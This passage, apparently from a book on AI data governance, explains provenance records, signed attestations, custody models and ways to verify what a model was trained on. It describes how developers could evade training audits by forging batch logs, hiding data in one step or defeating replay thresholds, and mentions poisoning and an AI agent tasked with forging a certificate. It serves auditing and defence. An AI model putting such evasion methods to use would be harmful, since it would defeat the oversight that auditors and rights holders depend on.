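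The W3C vocabulary handles change by defining an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, so changing one of those aspects produces a new entity. It treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, with the activity of driving between them. A crawled page and its cleaned text are likewise two entities, each with its own hash. The forensic rule against alteration still applies to each version, and the record shows how one version led to the next.

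Suppose the engineer who dropped 12,000 forum pages in June did it by running a spam filter over a batch of 40,000. Her record might contain these statements:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(filter-17-june, forum-v1) | The filter run of 17 June read the batch of 40,000 pages. |
| wasGeneratedBy(forum-v2, filter-17-june) | The run produced a file of 28,000 pages. |
| wasGeneratedBy(rejects, filter-17-june) | It also produced a file of the 12,000 rejected pages. |
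| wasDerivedFrom(forum-v2, forum-v1) | The 28,000 pages came from the 40,000. |
| wasAssociatedWith(filter-17-june, spamcheck-2.4, rules-v3) | Version 2.4 of the program did the filtering, following the third version of the rules. |
| wasAssociatedWith(filter-17-june, engineer-12) | An engineer was responsible for the run. |
| actedOnBehalfOf(engineer-12, developer) | She was working for the developer, which keeps some of the responsibility. |

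Each file would also have a hash or a Merkle root, and the run would have a start and end time. The rules are an entity too, so the record can show who changed them between the second and third versions.

The fourth statement is needed because the first two connect the files without showing that one derives from the other. A run can open a file that has no effect on what it produces. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. Somebody therefore has to decide whether one thing derives from another, and the standard doesn't specify how.

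A record can also be an entity with its own author and date, which W3C calls a bundle. An auditor can then ask who wrote the record of the June filtering and whether they wrote it in June.

### What a validity check can find

A program can check these statements against each other. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) sets out four kinds of constraint. Uniqueness constraints catch a run with two different start times. Type constraints catch a statement that has a file where a run should be. Impossibility constraints rule out certain combinations, such as one identifier for both an entity and an activity. Ordering constraints catch a raw file and a cleaned file that are recorded as derived from each other.

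The ordering constraints apply to events, not to clock times, because computers' clocks may disagree. A developer that wants to catch implausible dates has to add its own check. Start and end times are also optional.

The standard calls a record that passes valid, but De Nies points out that this is closer to what logicians call consistent. If the engineer never ran the filter and made up all seven statements, they would still pass. A record that omits 60,000 documents would also pass, as would one with no statements at all. Dookhan's paperwork was mostly consistent too. The check helps catch mistakes and makes lying a little harder, since a false entry has to agree with every other entry that mentions the same files. The standard recommends the check but doesn't require it.

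### Formulas for what depends on what

Database researchers had worked on a narrower version of this problem before W3C did. They studied how to trace a row returned by a query back to the tables the query combined. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for such a row. "Why" provenance is the source data that influenced whether the row exists, and "where" provenance is the place the row's contents came from.

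The source of a crawled page's text can differ from the reason the page is in the corpus. The text comes from a website, but the page may be included only because that site was on a list the staff approved in March. If the staff later remove the site from the list, the page should be removed too, even though none of its text came from the list. A record of only the text's source wouldn't show that the page's inclusion depended on the list.

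A bare list of influences can't always show which results to remove when an input is wrong. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example with two rows of a query result. Both rows have the same "why" provenance, the input rows r and s. But a database can produce the first row from r alone or from r and s together, and the second from s alone or from r and s together. If r turns out to be wrong, the first row has to be removed but the second can stay.

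Their solution is to attach a formula to every result. A plus sign joins alternatives, either of which would have been enough, and a multiplication sign joins inputs that the step needed together. Zero stands for an absent input, and 1 for one that nobody tracks. The two rows then have the formulas

2r² + r·s and 2s² + r·s

The first formula means that there are three ways to get the row. Two of them use r twice, and the third uses r and s once each. Setting r to zero turns the first formula into 0 and the second into 2s².

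The symbols follow most of the rules of school algebra but can't be subtracted or divided. They can be added in any order or multiplied in any order, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times zero is zero. Mathematicians call this a commutative semiring. Green and colleagues proved that certain standard ways of rewriting a query leave its formulas unchanged exactly when these rules hold. A database program can therefore rewrite a query in these ways to make it run faster without changing the provenance.

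In the example corpus, suppose two publishers delivered the same article as files a and b, and the developer kept one copy. A model, m, wrote a summary of another document, c, and later a summary of the article.

| Document | Formula | If c's owner withdraws it | If a's owner withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article | a + b | a + b | b |
| Summary of c | c·m | 0 | c·m |
| Summary of the article | (a + b)·m = a·m + b·m | a·m + b·m | b·m |

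Withdrawing c sets it to zero, which removes only the summary made from it. Withdrawing a leaves the article and its summary in place because b still supports the article. If a log only listed a, b, c and m as inputs, the developer would have to work this out by hand or delete too much. In *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, Tannen (2017) compares tracking only joint use to keeping a log, and argues that a system must also track alternatives.

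The developer can compute a formula once and evaluate it in several ways. To find the cheapest lawful supply, it replaces each symbol with a price, takes the lower price at every plus sign and adds prices at every multiplication sign. If a costs $3, b $5, c $4 and the use of m $1, the article costs $3 and the summary of c costs $5. Tannen does the same for levels of secrecy, taking the strictest level when sources are used together and the most open level when they are alternatives. Licences work similarly, but they don't form a single scale. A ban on commercial use and a ban on training rival models are different restrictions, so a text made from material under both has to keep both.

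The formula a + b also treats the copies as interchangeable, which is safe for exact duplicates. But if b is a later edition with two corrected paragraphs, and the developer kept a, then b's licence may not cover the text the developer has.

Deletion is harder to express, because plus and multiplication signs can't represent a page whose presence depends on another's absence. Suppose a rule removes every crawled page that matches a licensed document. If the publisher then withdraws the document, perhaps the crawled page should come back, because it was removed only for matching the licensed copy. Removing matches to the 500 test questions is the same kind of operation. Researchers have proposed several ways to add subtraction, but Tannen wrote in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information. For simple rules, a developer can keep a separate list of removals with the reason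 for each one. But when a filter keeps the best-scoring tenth of all pages, whether a page stays depends on how all the others score, so a list of reasons would be very long or very vague.

### Which model wrote the text

The symbol m covers many details. In W3C's terms, writing a summary is an activity that uses the source document and the prompt, and the model is a software agent associated with that activity. An agent can also be an entity with its own history, so the record can state who supplied the model and which version it was. The record lists the developer that gave the model the job as the party the model acted for.

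Each version of a model needs its own symbol. Suppose the 50,000 model-written documents came from four versions of one model, and the provider announces that the version it released in May had a fault. The developer can set the May version's symbol to zero and find the documents that version wrote, say 9,000 of them. If all four versions shared the symbol m, the developer would have to suspect all 50,000.

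A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record a hash of the model's files, but one that uses a model over the internet has to rely on the provider to report the version correctly. If a person edits text that a model wrote, the record should have separate entries for the generation and the edit, because a single label of "synthetic" or "human" can't show both.

When dataset makers keep no such records, others have to rebuild the history from descriptions. *OpenDataArena* (2025) does this for post-training datasets, such as fine-tuning data. It maps each dataset as a point and draws an arrow wherever one dataset borrows from another. A program starts with recent datasets and follows the arrows back to their ancestors, and people back up the automated checks. The work is difficult mainly because the documentation is informal and varies between datasets.

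*Tracing the Roots* (2026) divides similar work among three language models. GPT-5.1 looks for leads in datasets' README files, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises the pages they point to, and Gemini 2.5 Pro works out which dataset came from which. Flash, the faster model, does the bulk reading, while the other two handle the steps where an invented link would do the most harm. This is probably the best anyone can do for older datasets, but it only links whole datasets and can't find a source that no page mentions.

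### Signing each step

A PROV record describes a step but doesn't prove who wrote the record. Software engineers have the same problem when they build a program from source code, and they handle it with attestations, which are signed statements about each step. In-toto, an open framework for attestations, works roughly as follows. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may sign for each, and which files pass from one to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A checker then confirms that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next. If someone replaced a file between cleaning and deduplication, the hashes wouldn't match.

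This is fairly close to a forensic handover, in which both parties sign. The cleaning team signs for the data it passed on, and the deduplication team signs for the data it received.

SLSA, an industry specification pronounced "salsa", recommends in-toto's format and adds rules about what an attestation should contain and how hard it should be to forge. Version 1.2 has three levels for the building of software, above a level zero with no requirements. They carry over to a cleaning step without much strain:

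| Level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for cleaning text | Who could still forge the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the program was built | The engineer's script writes a log | Anyone who can edit the log |
| 2 | A hosted build platform writes and signs the record | A shared processing service signs the log | Someone willing to attack the service, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform isolates each run and keeps its signing key out of reach | The engineer's own code can't touch the key | Whoever runs the service, or finds a serious flaw in it |

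The third level would have helped at the Hinton laboratory in Boston. If its instruments had signed their results with a key the chemists couldn't reach, Dookhan could not have reported a test that no instrument had run, although she could still have put the wrong powder in the instrument.

All of this moves trust from the engineer to the signing system. SLSA's guiding principles treat some trusted platform as unavoidable and recommend having as few as possible, so that experts can examine each one closely. But when a trusted platform fails, everyone who relies on it is affected. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into a software company's build platform and added malicious code during each build.

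The specification also does not address a producer that makes malicious software on purpose, which is the case that worries an auditor most. It can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation the customer already trusts. Applied to data, it protects an honest developer from a rogue engineer, but a dishonest developer that owns the processing service also owns the signing key and can forge records. Moving the service to an outside cloud company would help, since the developer would then need an accomplice to forge a record, but the developer would still choose which files to send.

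A high level also doesn't guarantee a full list of inputs, because SLSA's records list a build's dependencies (the other components it draws on) only on a best-effort basis. The SLSA project has considered a fourth level with hermetic builds, which can't use anything outside the declared list. For the example corpus, this would prevent a cleaning run from opening an unrecorded file, which would help an auditor much more than another signature would.

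An output's level also doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs. A level-3 run over the undocumented 2019 pages would give them an excellent record from today onwards and none before. This is acceptable for software, because SLSA starts the chain at code that people wrote or reviewed, but many problems with data arise before the recorded chain begins.

An auditor can avoid trusting the service by repeating the step. If two independent systems run the same deduplication program on the same input and get identical files, a forger would have to corrupt both. SLSA warns that the systems must be truly independent, since a single flaw in shared software could compromise them all. Closed-source companies have to show their source to whoever repeats the build, and a developer with a confidential corpus would likewise have to share its data. The developer could build a second system in-house, but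 outsiders would then have to trust the developer.

### Bills of materials

SLSA compares a software bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and its own rules to the safety procedures that make the label believable. Companies use bills of materials mainly to look for components with known security flaws and to check licences.

The two common bill-of-materials formats now cover data as well. CycloneDX has let companies list datasets and machine-learning models as components since 2023, and SPDX added a dataset profile in 2024. For a single dataset, a bill of materials adds little to a datasheet and a good manifest. It is useful mainly when many products share a component. If researchers discovered poisoned pages in a public collection of forum posts, a hospital that uses thirty models could search their bills of materials for the collection's identifier that afternoon. With datasheets,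 someone would have to read thirty documents that may call the collection by different names.

The search works only if the bills of materials name the collection. A bill usually comes from the company that sells the product, so it has the same weakness as Sourcelume's "complete" setting. A signed build record can show how and when the company generated the list. A list that a program produced from the files the cleaning run opened deserves more confidence than one an employee typed from memory.

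### Mixing rules from other industries

Timber, food and chemical companies have long had to keep custody of things they mix and transform. ISO's *Chain of custody* (ISO 22095, 2020) sorts their methods into five models, from strictest to loosest. In the table, "certified" goods have the characteristic the chain is meant to preserve, such as sustainable production. For the example corpus, "certified" means that the developer has a licence.

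| Model | Rule for goods | Equivalent in the example corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Goods from a single source stay separate throughout | Each publisher's documents keep their own label |
| Segregated | Certified goods from several sources may mix with each other | All 200,000 licensed documents go into one pool, and nobody records which came from whom |
| Controlled blending | Certified and other goods mix in a known proportion | Every portion of the training data is 20% licensed |
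| Mass balance | Certified and other goods mix, and the proportion holds only on average | The year's corpora are 20% licensed between them, but one of them may have no licensed text |
| Book and claim | Companies trade the claims separately from the goods | The developer buys credits for licensed text and trains on something else |

Only the first model lets a buyer identify the source. A company may use the same model as its supplier or a looser one, but never a stricter one, because a mill can't recover the identity of logs that have already been mixed. With data, a developer can still pick a publisher's documents out of a mixed pool years later, if the publisher kept its list of hashes and the files are unchanged. Once engineers have cleaned the text and discarded the links to the original files, the developer has much the same problem as the mill.

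ISO also distinguishes buyers who want the item they receive to have the characteristic from buyers who only want their purchase to support production of that kind somewhere in the market, as with green electricity. The mass balance and book-and-claim models satisfy only the second group.

### Does mass balance work for data?

Under mass balance, a factory that mixes 200 tonnes of certified cocoa with 800 tonnes of ordinary cocoa may sell a fifth of its chocolate as certified, even though nobody knows which beans went into which bar. The claim is accurate in total because the factory can't sell more certified chocolate than its certified beans allow. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), a newer standard devoted to mass balance, recommends it where stricter models aren't feasible and no one can tell which products came from which inputs.

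Neither condition holds for a collection of documents. W3C explains that an activity can use something up, as a cook does with eggs, or leave it available indefinitely, as a program does when it reads a file. A developer can copy all 200,000 of its licensed documents into each of ten corpora. The amount that goes in doesn't limit the amount that comes out, so there is nothing to balance. Documents are also easy to keep separate. A chemical company may have to spend millions on a second set of pipes and tanks, while a developer only has to add a label of a few dozen bytes to each document.

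Averages are also the wrong measure for the three faults. A licensed novel doesn't make up for a pirated one, and 460 unseen test questions don't make up for the 40 that the crawler collected. Any rounding in a mass-balance account would hide the few poisoned images that changed a model's behaviour in Carlini and colleagues' test.

ISO considers book and claim most suitable for intangible products, and data is intangible. But documents are easy to tell apart, unlike ISO's example of electricity, which customers use up and nobody can sort by origin once it is on the grid.

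Permissions are a better case because, unlike files, they can run out. If a publisher sells a developer the right to train three models, the developer needs a record of the rights it has bought and used, and a rule against counting any right twice. ISO's 2026 standard has clauses on both.

A trained model also resembles the vat of cocoa more than the corpus does, because nobody can point to the part of the model that came from licensed text. Mass balance would be a reasonable way to share a model's revenue among publishers according to how much text each supplied. Such a scheme would pay authors as a group, but the novelist could not use it to find out whether her book was in the corpus, and it would not make an unlicensed copy lawful.

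Recording the number of pages entering and leaving each step also helps auditors find discrepancies. In the June filtering, 40,000 pages went in, 28,000 passed and 12,000 failed, so the totals match. If 28,300 had passed and 12,000 had failed, an auditor would ask where the extra 300 came from. Steps that split or merge documents change the count, so they need a recorded conversion between inputs and outputs, as a mill does when it turns logs into planks.

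### What the records cost

Storage is a minor expense for the example corpus. If each document goes through ten steps and each entry takes 200 bytes, the full history takes 2 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes for the crawled pages. On the same assumptions, a corpus of 10 billion documents would need 20 terabytes. Recording one entry per batch would take far less space, but nobody could then trace an individual document through the steps.

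Measurements from real systems are scarce, and they mostly cover training runs rather than data preparation. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, a program that writes PROV records of a model's settings, files and measurements. One such record took up 39.82 megabytes as text. Moving its long series of numbers into Zarr, a format designed for numerical data, reduced the combined size of the record and its data by 93%, to 2.74 megabytes. The paper also describes a project with the Oak Ridge National Laboratory that trained satellite-image models on up to 128 processors, but it does not measure how much the recording slowed the training.

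*Mycroft* (2025) describes a system that ByteDance uses during training to find faults in the traffic between processors. A job on 10,000 processors produces about 3 terabytes of traces a day, which one server with fewer than 64 processor cores analyses. These traces contain no data lineage, but their volume shows that large companies can already record 20 terabytes, about a week's worth of traces, without difficulty. ByteDance discards its traces after a day, but lineage records must last longer because an auditor may need them three years later.

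The added run time depends on the method. Tannen reports an overhead of about 30% for provenance formulas in Orchestra, a research system for sharing databases. Hashing adds far less. A modern processor core can compute SHA-256 at around a gigabyte a second, so hashing the 70 gigabytes of crawled pages would take little more than a minute.

Developers can get much of this from ordinary tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a common pairing of DVC, which ties each version of the code to the exact bytes of its input data, with MLflow, which logs the settings and results of each training run. The book says the pairing yields full lineage, which is true for files and runs. But if a file holds 100,000 documents and one is removed, the tools will show that the file changed, but not why the document was removed, unless the engineers log the reason themselves.

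The larger burden is probably the engineers' time. Padovani and colleagues attribute the low use of provenance tools partly to the extra work they involve and partly to benefits that are slow to appear. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies on monitoring, documenting and auditing machine-learning systems, including provenance records. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production or over long periods. A developer that wants to know what document-level records would require across a frontier-sized corpus would mostly have to find out for itself.

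## Proving that a model was trained on the recorded data and nothing else

The records described so far end when the data is ready for use. They don't show whether the training run used all 1,000,000 documents in the example corpus, only some of them, or all of them plus 60,000 others.

Training is a long series of small calculations, which gives an auditor something to check. A language model consists of numbers called weights. In each step, the program takes a batch of documents and shifts every weight slightly so that the model would predict those documents better:

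wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, Bₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights before step t, Bₜ for the batch, and η for the size of the shift. The gradient, g, is the direction in which the model's average error on the batch grows fastest, so the program shifts the weights the opposite way. Most programs also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser state. Suppose the developer trains a model with a billion weights on batches of 100 documents, and one pass through the corpus takes 10,000 steps.

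If an auditor knew the starting weights and confirmed that every step used a recorded batch, the completeness claim would follow, because nothing else enters the formula. But repeating all 10,000 steps would cost as much as the training did. Four methods spare the auditor that work, and each has its own assumptions:

| Method | What the auditor does | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
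| Replay | Repeats some steps from saved weights and compares the results | The other steps were honest too, and small numerical differences are innocent |
| Statistical checks | Tests saved weights for traces of the declared data | Undeclared data would leave a visible trace |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Checks a short mathematical proof of the calculation | The cryptography is sound, and the proof describes what the processors really did |
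| Secure hardware | Checks a signature that a chip made | The chip's maker is honest, and nobody has broken into the chip |

### Replaying parts of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. It assumes that a thief would have the final weights but not the training history. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals as checkpoints and logs which documents went into each batch, their hashes and the training settings. The developer then encrypts the log for the auditor and signs it.

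The auditor first examines the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test can compare them with the distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, as does each earlier model back to a random start. Otherwise, a developer could train on a pirated library for a month and present the resulting weights as its starting point.

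Next, the auditor loads a checkpoint, reruns the training steps that follow it on the logged batches, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore accepts any difference below a threshold.

To save work, Jia and colleagues have the auditor repeat only the largest updates in each pass through the data. For the example model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps produces 100 checkpoints of 2 gigabytes each, or 200 gigabytes in total. An auditor who repeats the training between checkpoints for five of the 100 intervals sees about 50,000 documents, which a publisher with a confidential licence might object to.

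Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, produced false logs that passed the audit with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. If the auditor always repeats the largest updates, an attacker can make the honest ones the largest. Nobody has a precise model of the rounding noise, so the threshold is partly a guess. Fang and colleagues concluded that no one could build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

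Their attacker has a stolen model but no training history. A developer that wants to hide some data has an easier task, because it has genuine checkpoints and needs to lie about only a few batches.

A newer scheme, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), randomly selects which stretches of training to repeat. The developer publishes a Merkle root of its checkpoints after each pass, and the random number used for the selection is generated only then. Repeating the selected stretches took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the auditor also trains a reference model to learn what honest training looks like. Few auditors could afford that for a large language model.

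### Looking for traces in the weights

An auditor can also test checkpoints without repeating any training, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed. The method relies on language models briefly overfitting to the documents they have just seen, according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). A checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the batches logged just before it. If it doesn't, the developer probably trained on something else at that point.

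This is reasonably fast, and it can expose a developer that lists documents it never used. It is poor at detecting undeclared documents, because the traces of 1,000,000 declared documents would still be there if the developer had trained on 60,000 more. Liu and Sharma tested the method on undeclared additions and could not detect them reliably.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar weakness in statistics recorded during training. No detector they tried scored a fabricated run that copied genuine statistics as more suspicious than an honest one. They could expose the fabrication only by repeating the training steps. Statistical checks can therefore support a claim that a model was trained on the recorded data, but they are weak evidence that it was trained on nothing else.

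### Different data, nearly the same update

Replaying a training step shows an auditor that the logged batch leads from one checkpoint to the next, but a different batch might lead there too. Each step uses the average gradient over the batch, and batches of quite different documents can have nearly the same average.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call the resulting trick forging. Suppose the novelist's book was in batch 4,217. After she complains, the developer draws a pool of permitted documents, forms many random batches from it, and logs the one whose update is closest to that of the original batch. If repeating the step with this batch gives a result within the threshold, the log supports the claim that her book was never used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) used forged logs to rebut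 claims that a particular item was in the training data.

Thudi and colleagues concluded that nobody can formally prove from a training log that a document was absent from the training data. In their view, a developer can at most offer auditors evidence that it ran a particular algorithm.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replied in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the published attacks are easy to detect. They measured the noise between honest repetitions of training and compared it with the errors that forged batches leave. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the noise in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a coarser format. Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 was much harder to detect, and in bfloat16 the error was sometimes no larger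 than the noise.

That exception matters because developers of large models commonly train in bfloat16 with batches far larger than 100, and each document has less effect in a larger batch. The largest model in these tests had 5.7 million weights, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

The error threshold is also hard to set. For one small image model, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave errors of around 10⁻⁸, while a different type could give 10⁻⁶. An auditor who insists on 10⁻⁸ may reject an honest developer, but allowing 10⁻⁶ lets a forger's errors be 100 times larger. Suliman and colleagues got no error when they used the original hardware and software and switched off automatic speed tuning. Other researchers argue that auditors should require this result and treat any difference as evidence of cheating.

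Committing to the data early helps more than a better threshold. If the developer gives an outside party a hash of each batch as training proceeds, it can't swap a batch after a novelist complains. It would have to forge the entry during training, before it knew which books would cause trouble. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two of the published search methods.

How much a forged training record matters depends on what it conceals. If a batch containing a test question produced exactly the same weights as 100 permitted documents would have, that training step did not inflate the model's score. But a developer that trained on a novelist's book still copied it, even if permitted documents would have produced the same weights.

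Thudi and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker chose and ordered ordinary examples so that their gradients imitated those of poisoned ones. The model learned behaviour that was not in its data. A complete and accurate record of such a run could contain no harmful documents. The developer should therefore commit, before training, to the random number that determines the order of the batches.

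### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, combines early commitment with random replay. While the model trains, a program on the developer's computers writes a certificate with an entry for every step:

1. Before the step, the program hashes the batch and records short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state.
2. The developer's processors carry out the step.
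3. The program records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
4. It computes a number from all these values, which decides whether to check the step. In the tests, it picked about one step in 100.
5. For a picked step, it restores the earlier state, repeats the calculation by the declared procedure and compares the results.
6. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one by hash, and never uses that signing key again.

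The developer must commit to the outcome of a step before anyone knows whether the program will check it. Without repeating any training, the auditor later reads the certificate and confirms that the links are valid, that the program followed the draws, and that the final weights match the record.

Each batch gets a hash of the whole batch and a hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length. The novelist could therefore hash a passage from her book and search the certificate for that hash, but this would find only exact wording.

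Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the smaller result. If the result has 20 numbers for each row of weights, anyone who changes a row without changing the result must alter at least 21 weights in that row.

Liu and Sharma also had to stop a developer from hiding documents inside the training program while declaring an innocent batch. The system therefore extracts the compiled code for a training step, measures its size and uses that same code for the replays.

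They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they trained on two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. When they replaced, added or removed training text, the detection rates closely matched the theory. They also tried to change how a finished 100-million-weight model behaved on chosen text while keeping its projection the same. The system detected every altered version they report.

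The certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that signs it, and that program runs on the developer's machines. In the fast version, the designers obfuscated the program, scrambling its code to make its keys and inner workings hard to extract. They assume that the developer can neither copy nor imitate the program. Their formal argument also covers using a cryptographic proof instead of obfuscation, but the speed figures are for the obfuscated version.

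As a test, they gave an AI agent the software and asked it to produce a false certificate, which it had not done after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. A company with billions of dollars at stake could spend far longer on the problem, and researchers have often broken this kind of obfuscation before.

The starting weights are another weak point. The auditor receives a copy, but the system doesn't establish where they came from, because its designers wanted it to work for fine-tuning too. Nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether they were trained on pirated books. For a model trained from scratch, the auditor could also test whether the starting weights are random, as in proof of learning.

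### What if all the hidden data is in one step?

If the program replays a share p of the steps, and k steps are false, the chance that it replays at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 100 documents a step, the 60,000 undeclared documents take up 600 steps, and replaying 1% of steps has a 99.8% chance of catching the developer. Forty test questions fit into a single batch, so the chance of detecting them is only 1%. Larger batches also make detection less likely. At 4,000 documents a step, the 60,000 documents take up only 15 steps, and the chance falls to 14%.

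Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of inserted text large enough to poison a model. In those tests, they spread the insertions evenly over the run, which makes them easiest to catch. Their mathematical guarantee also covers concentrated insertions, but it is weak for them. For one false step at a 1% replay rate, the guaranteed chance of detection is at most 1%.

The guarantee is even weaker if the change also evades the projection. A replay then compares only one randomly chosen weight, so the guaranteed chance of detection is 1% multiplied by the share of weights that changed. For 21 altered weights out of 100 million, that is about two in a billion. This is a theoretical worst case, and none of the attempted attacks achieved it.

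A false step can also hide more than one step's worth of training. Between steps 5,000 and 5,001, the developer could secretly train for a week on any data, then record the resulting weights as the outcome of one update. The entries on either side would still link up, so this would go undetected unless the draw picked that step. Under the mathematical guarantee, this counts the same as a step with one wrong document.

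Retrying is a smaller danger than it seems because small cheats rarely need it. The rules also count an abandoned run as a failure, so a developer can't simply start again whenever the draw goes against it. Liu and Sharma add that a developer would need about 100 full training runs to get one cheat past the checks. That figure holds for a cheat spread over roughly 460 steps, but a one-step cheat has a 99% chance of passing on the first attempt.

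Replaying more steps makes unrecorded training easier to catch, and each replay takes roughly as much compute as one training step. A verifier could also replay the largest updates along with a random sample. A week of secret training would probably move the weights much further than an ordinary step, and splitting it into many small updates would give the random sample more chances to catch one. Liu and Sharma do not test this combination. It would do little to catch a developer that hid forty test questions in a batch of normal size, though one ordinary step on them would also teach the model fairly little.

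### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. For training, the developer first commits to the documents and weights, for example with Merkle roots. It then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them. Since the proof can cover every step, the developer can no longer hide the data in one step. Forging also becomes harder, because the equations leave no allowance for rounding noise.

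*zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first such proof for deep learning. According to Liu and Sharma, the proof takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights.

Proving time rises steeply with model size. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give figures for VeriLoRA, a system for proving a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small add-on. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 10,000 steps that normally take 20 to 40 minutes need two to four weeks of proving.

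Part of the reason is that AI processors work fastest with short, approximate numbers, while these proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues note that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

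*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, though Xia and colleagues could find no model size for that result. The proofs for a whole run combine into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which an auditor can check in a fifth of a second. Of these systems, this one comes closest to a custody record. It ties the proof to a manifest of sources, licences and processing steps, and it can prove that the developer kept within a quota for each source. It also proves how the developer chose the batches, which guards against manipulation of their order. The fine-tuned models' perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, rose by 2% to 3%.

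Both systems start from an existing base model and prove only the fine-tuning. A developer could prove that it fine-tuned a model on 5,000 licensed documents and nothing else, even if the base model had been trained on millions of pirated books.

Some researchers have looked for proofs that don't follow every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) relies on a model being close to the best possible fit to the committed data. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a model does on inputs the auditor picks, with an amount of work that doesn't grow with the length of training. A large network can fit the same data well with many different sets of weights, so a good fit to the recorded documents wouldn't rule out training on other documents too.

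These proofs also don't keep everything confidential. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the checker has to know which algorithm the developer claims to have run.

### A design for frontier models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that both the high cost and the loss of confidentiality are avoidable. It puts the usual estimate of the cost of verification at about 500,000 times that of ordinary training. For a 405-billion-weight model, it estimates an extra 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run.

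Proving only samples avoids most of the proving work. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of its procedure and Merkle roots of its dataset and starting weights. During training, it publishes roots of selected intermediate results at every step. The auditor later picks a step and some numbers within it, and the developer proves that the committed data and procedure produced those numbers, without revealing the procedure. If 1% of the numbers in a set are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses them all with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

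That tiny probability applies only within a step the auditor has picked. The chance of picking a false step is still the one given in the table above, so a single false step remains hard to find.

| System | What it checks | Largest model tested | Extra work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | About 1% of steps | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time |
| VeriLoRA | Every number in a fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step itself |
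| Akgül and colleagues | Every fine-tuning step | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds a step |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Samples from steps the auditor picks | None, a design only | 2% to 10%, estimated for 405 billion |

Nobody has built the system in the last row. Its designers expect a working version to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. The one they call riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of the gradients) for a model with at least a million weights. They write that no one has demonstrated this, but they also cite VeriLoRA as proving it for a model with 13 billion weights. Perhaps they mean a proof in the processors' own number format, which VeriLoRA replaces with a simpler one.

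### Secure hardware and outside witnesses

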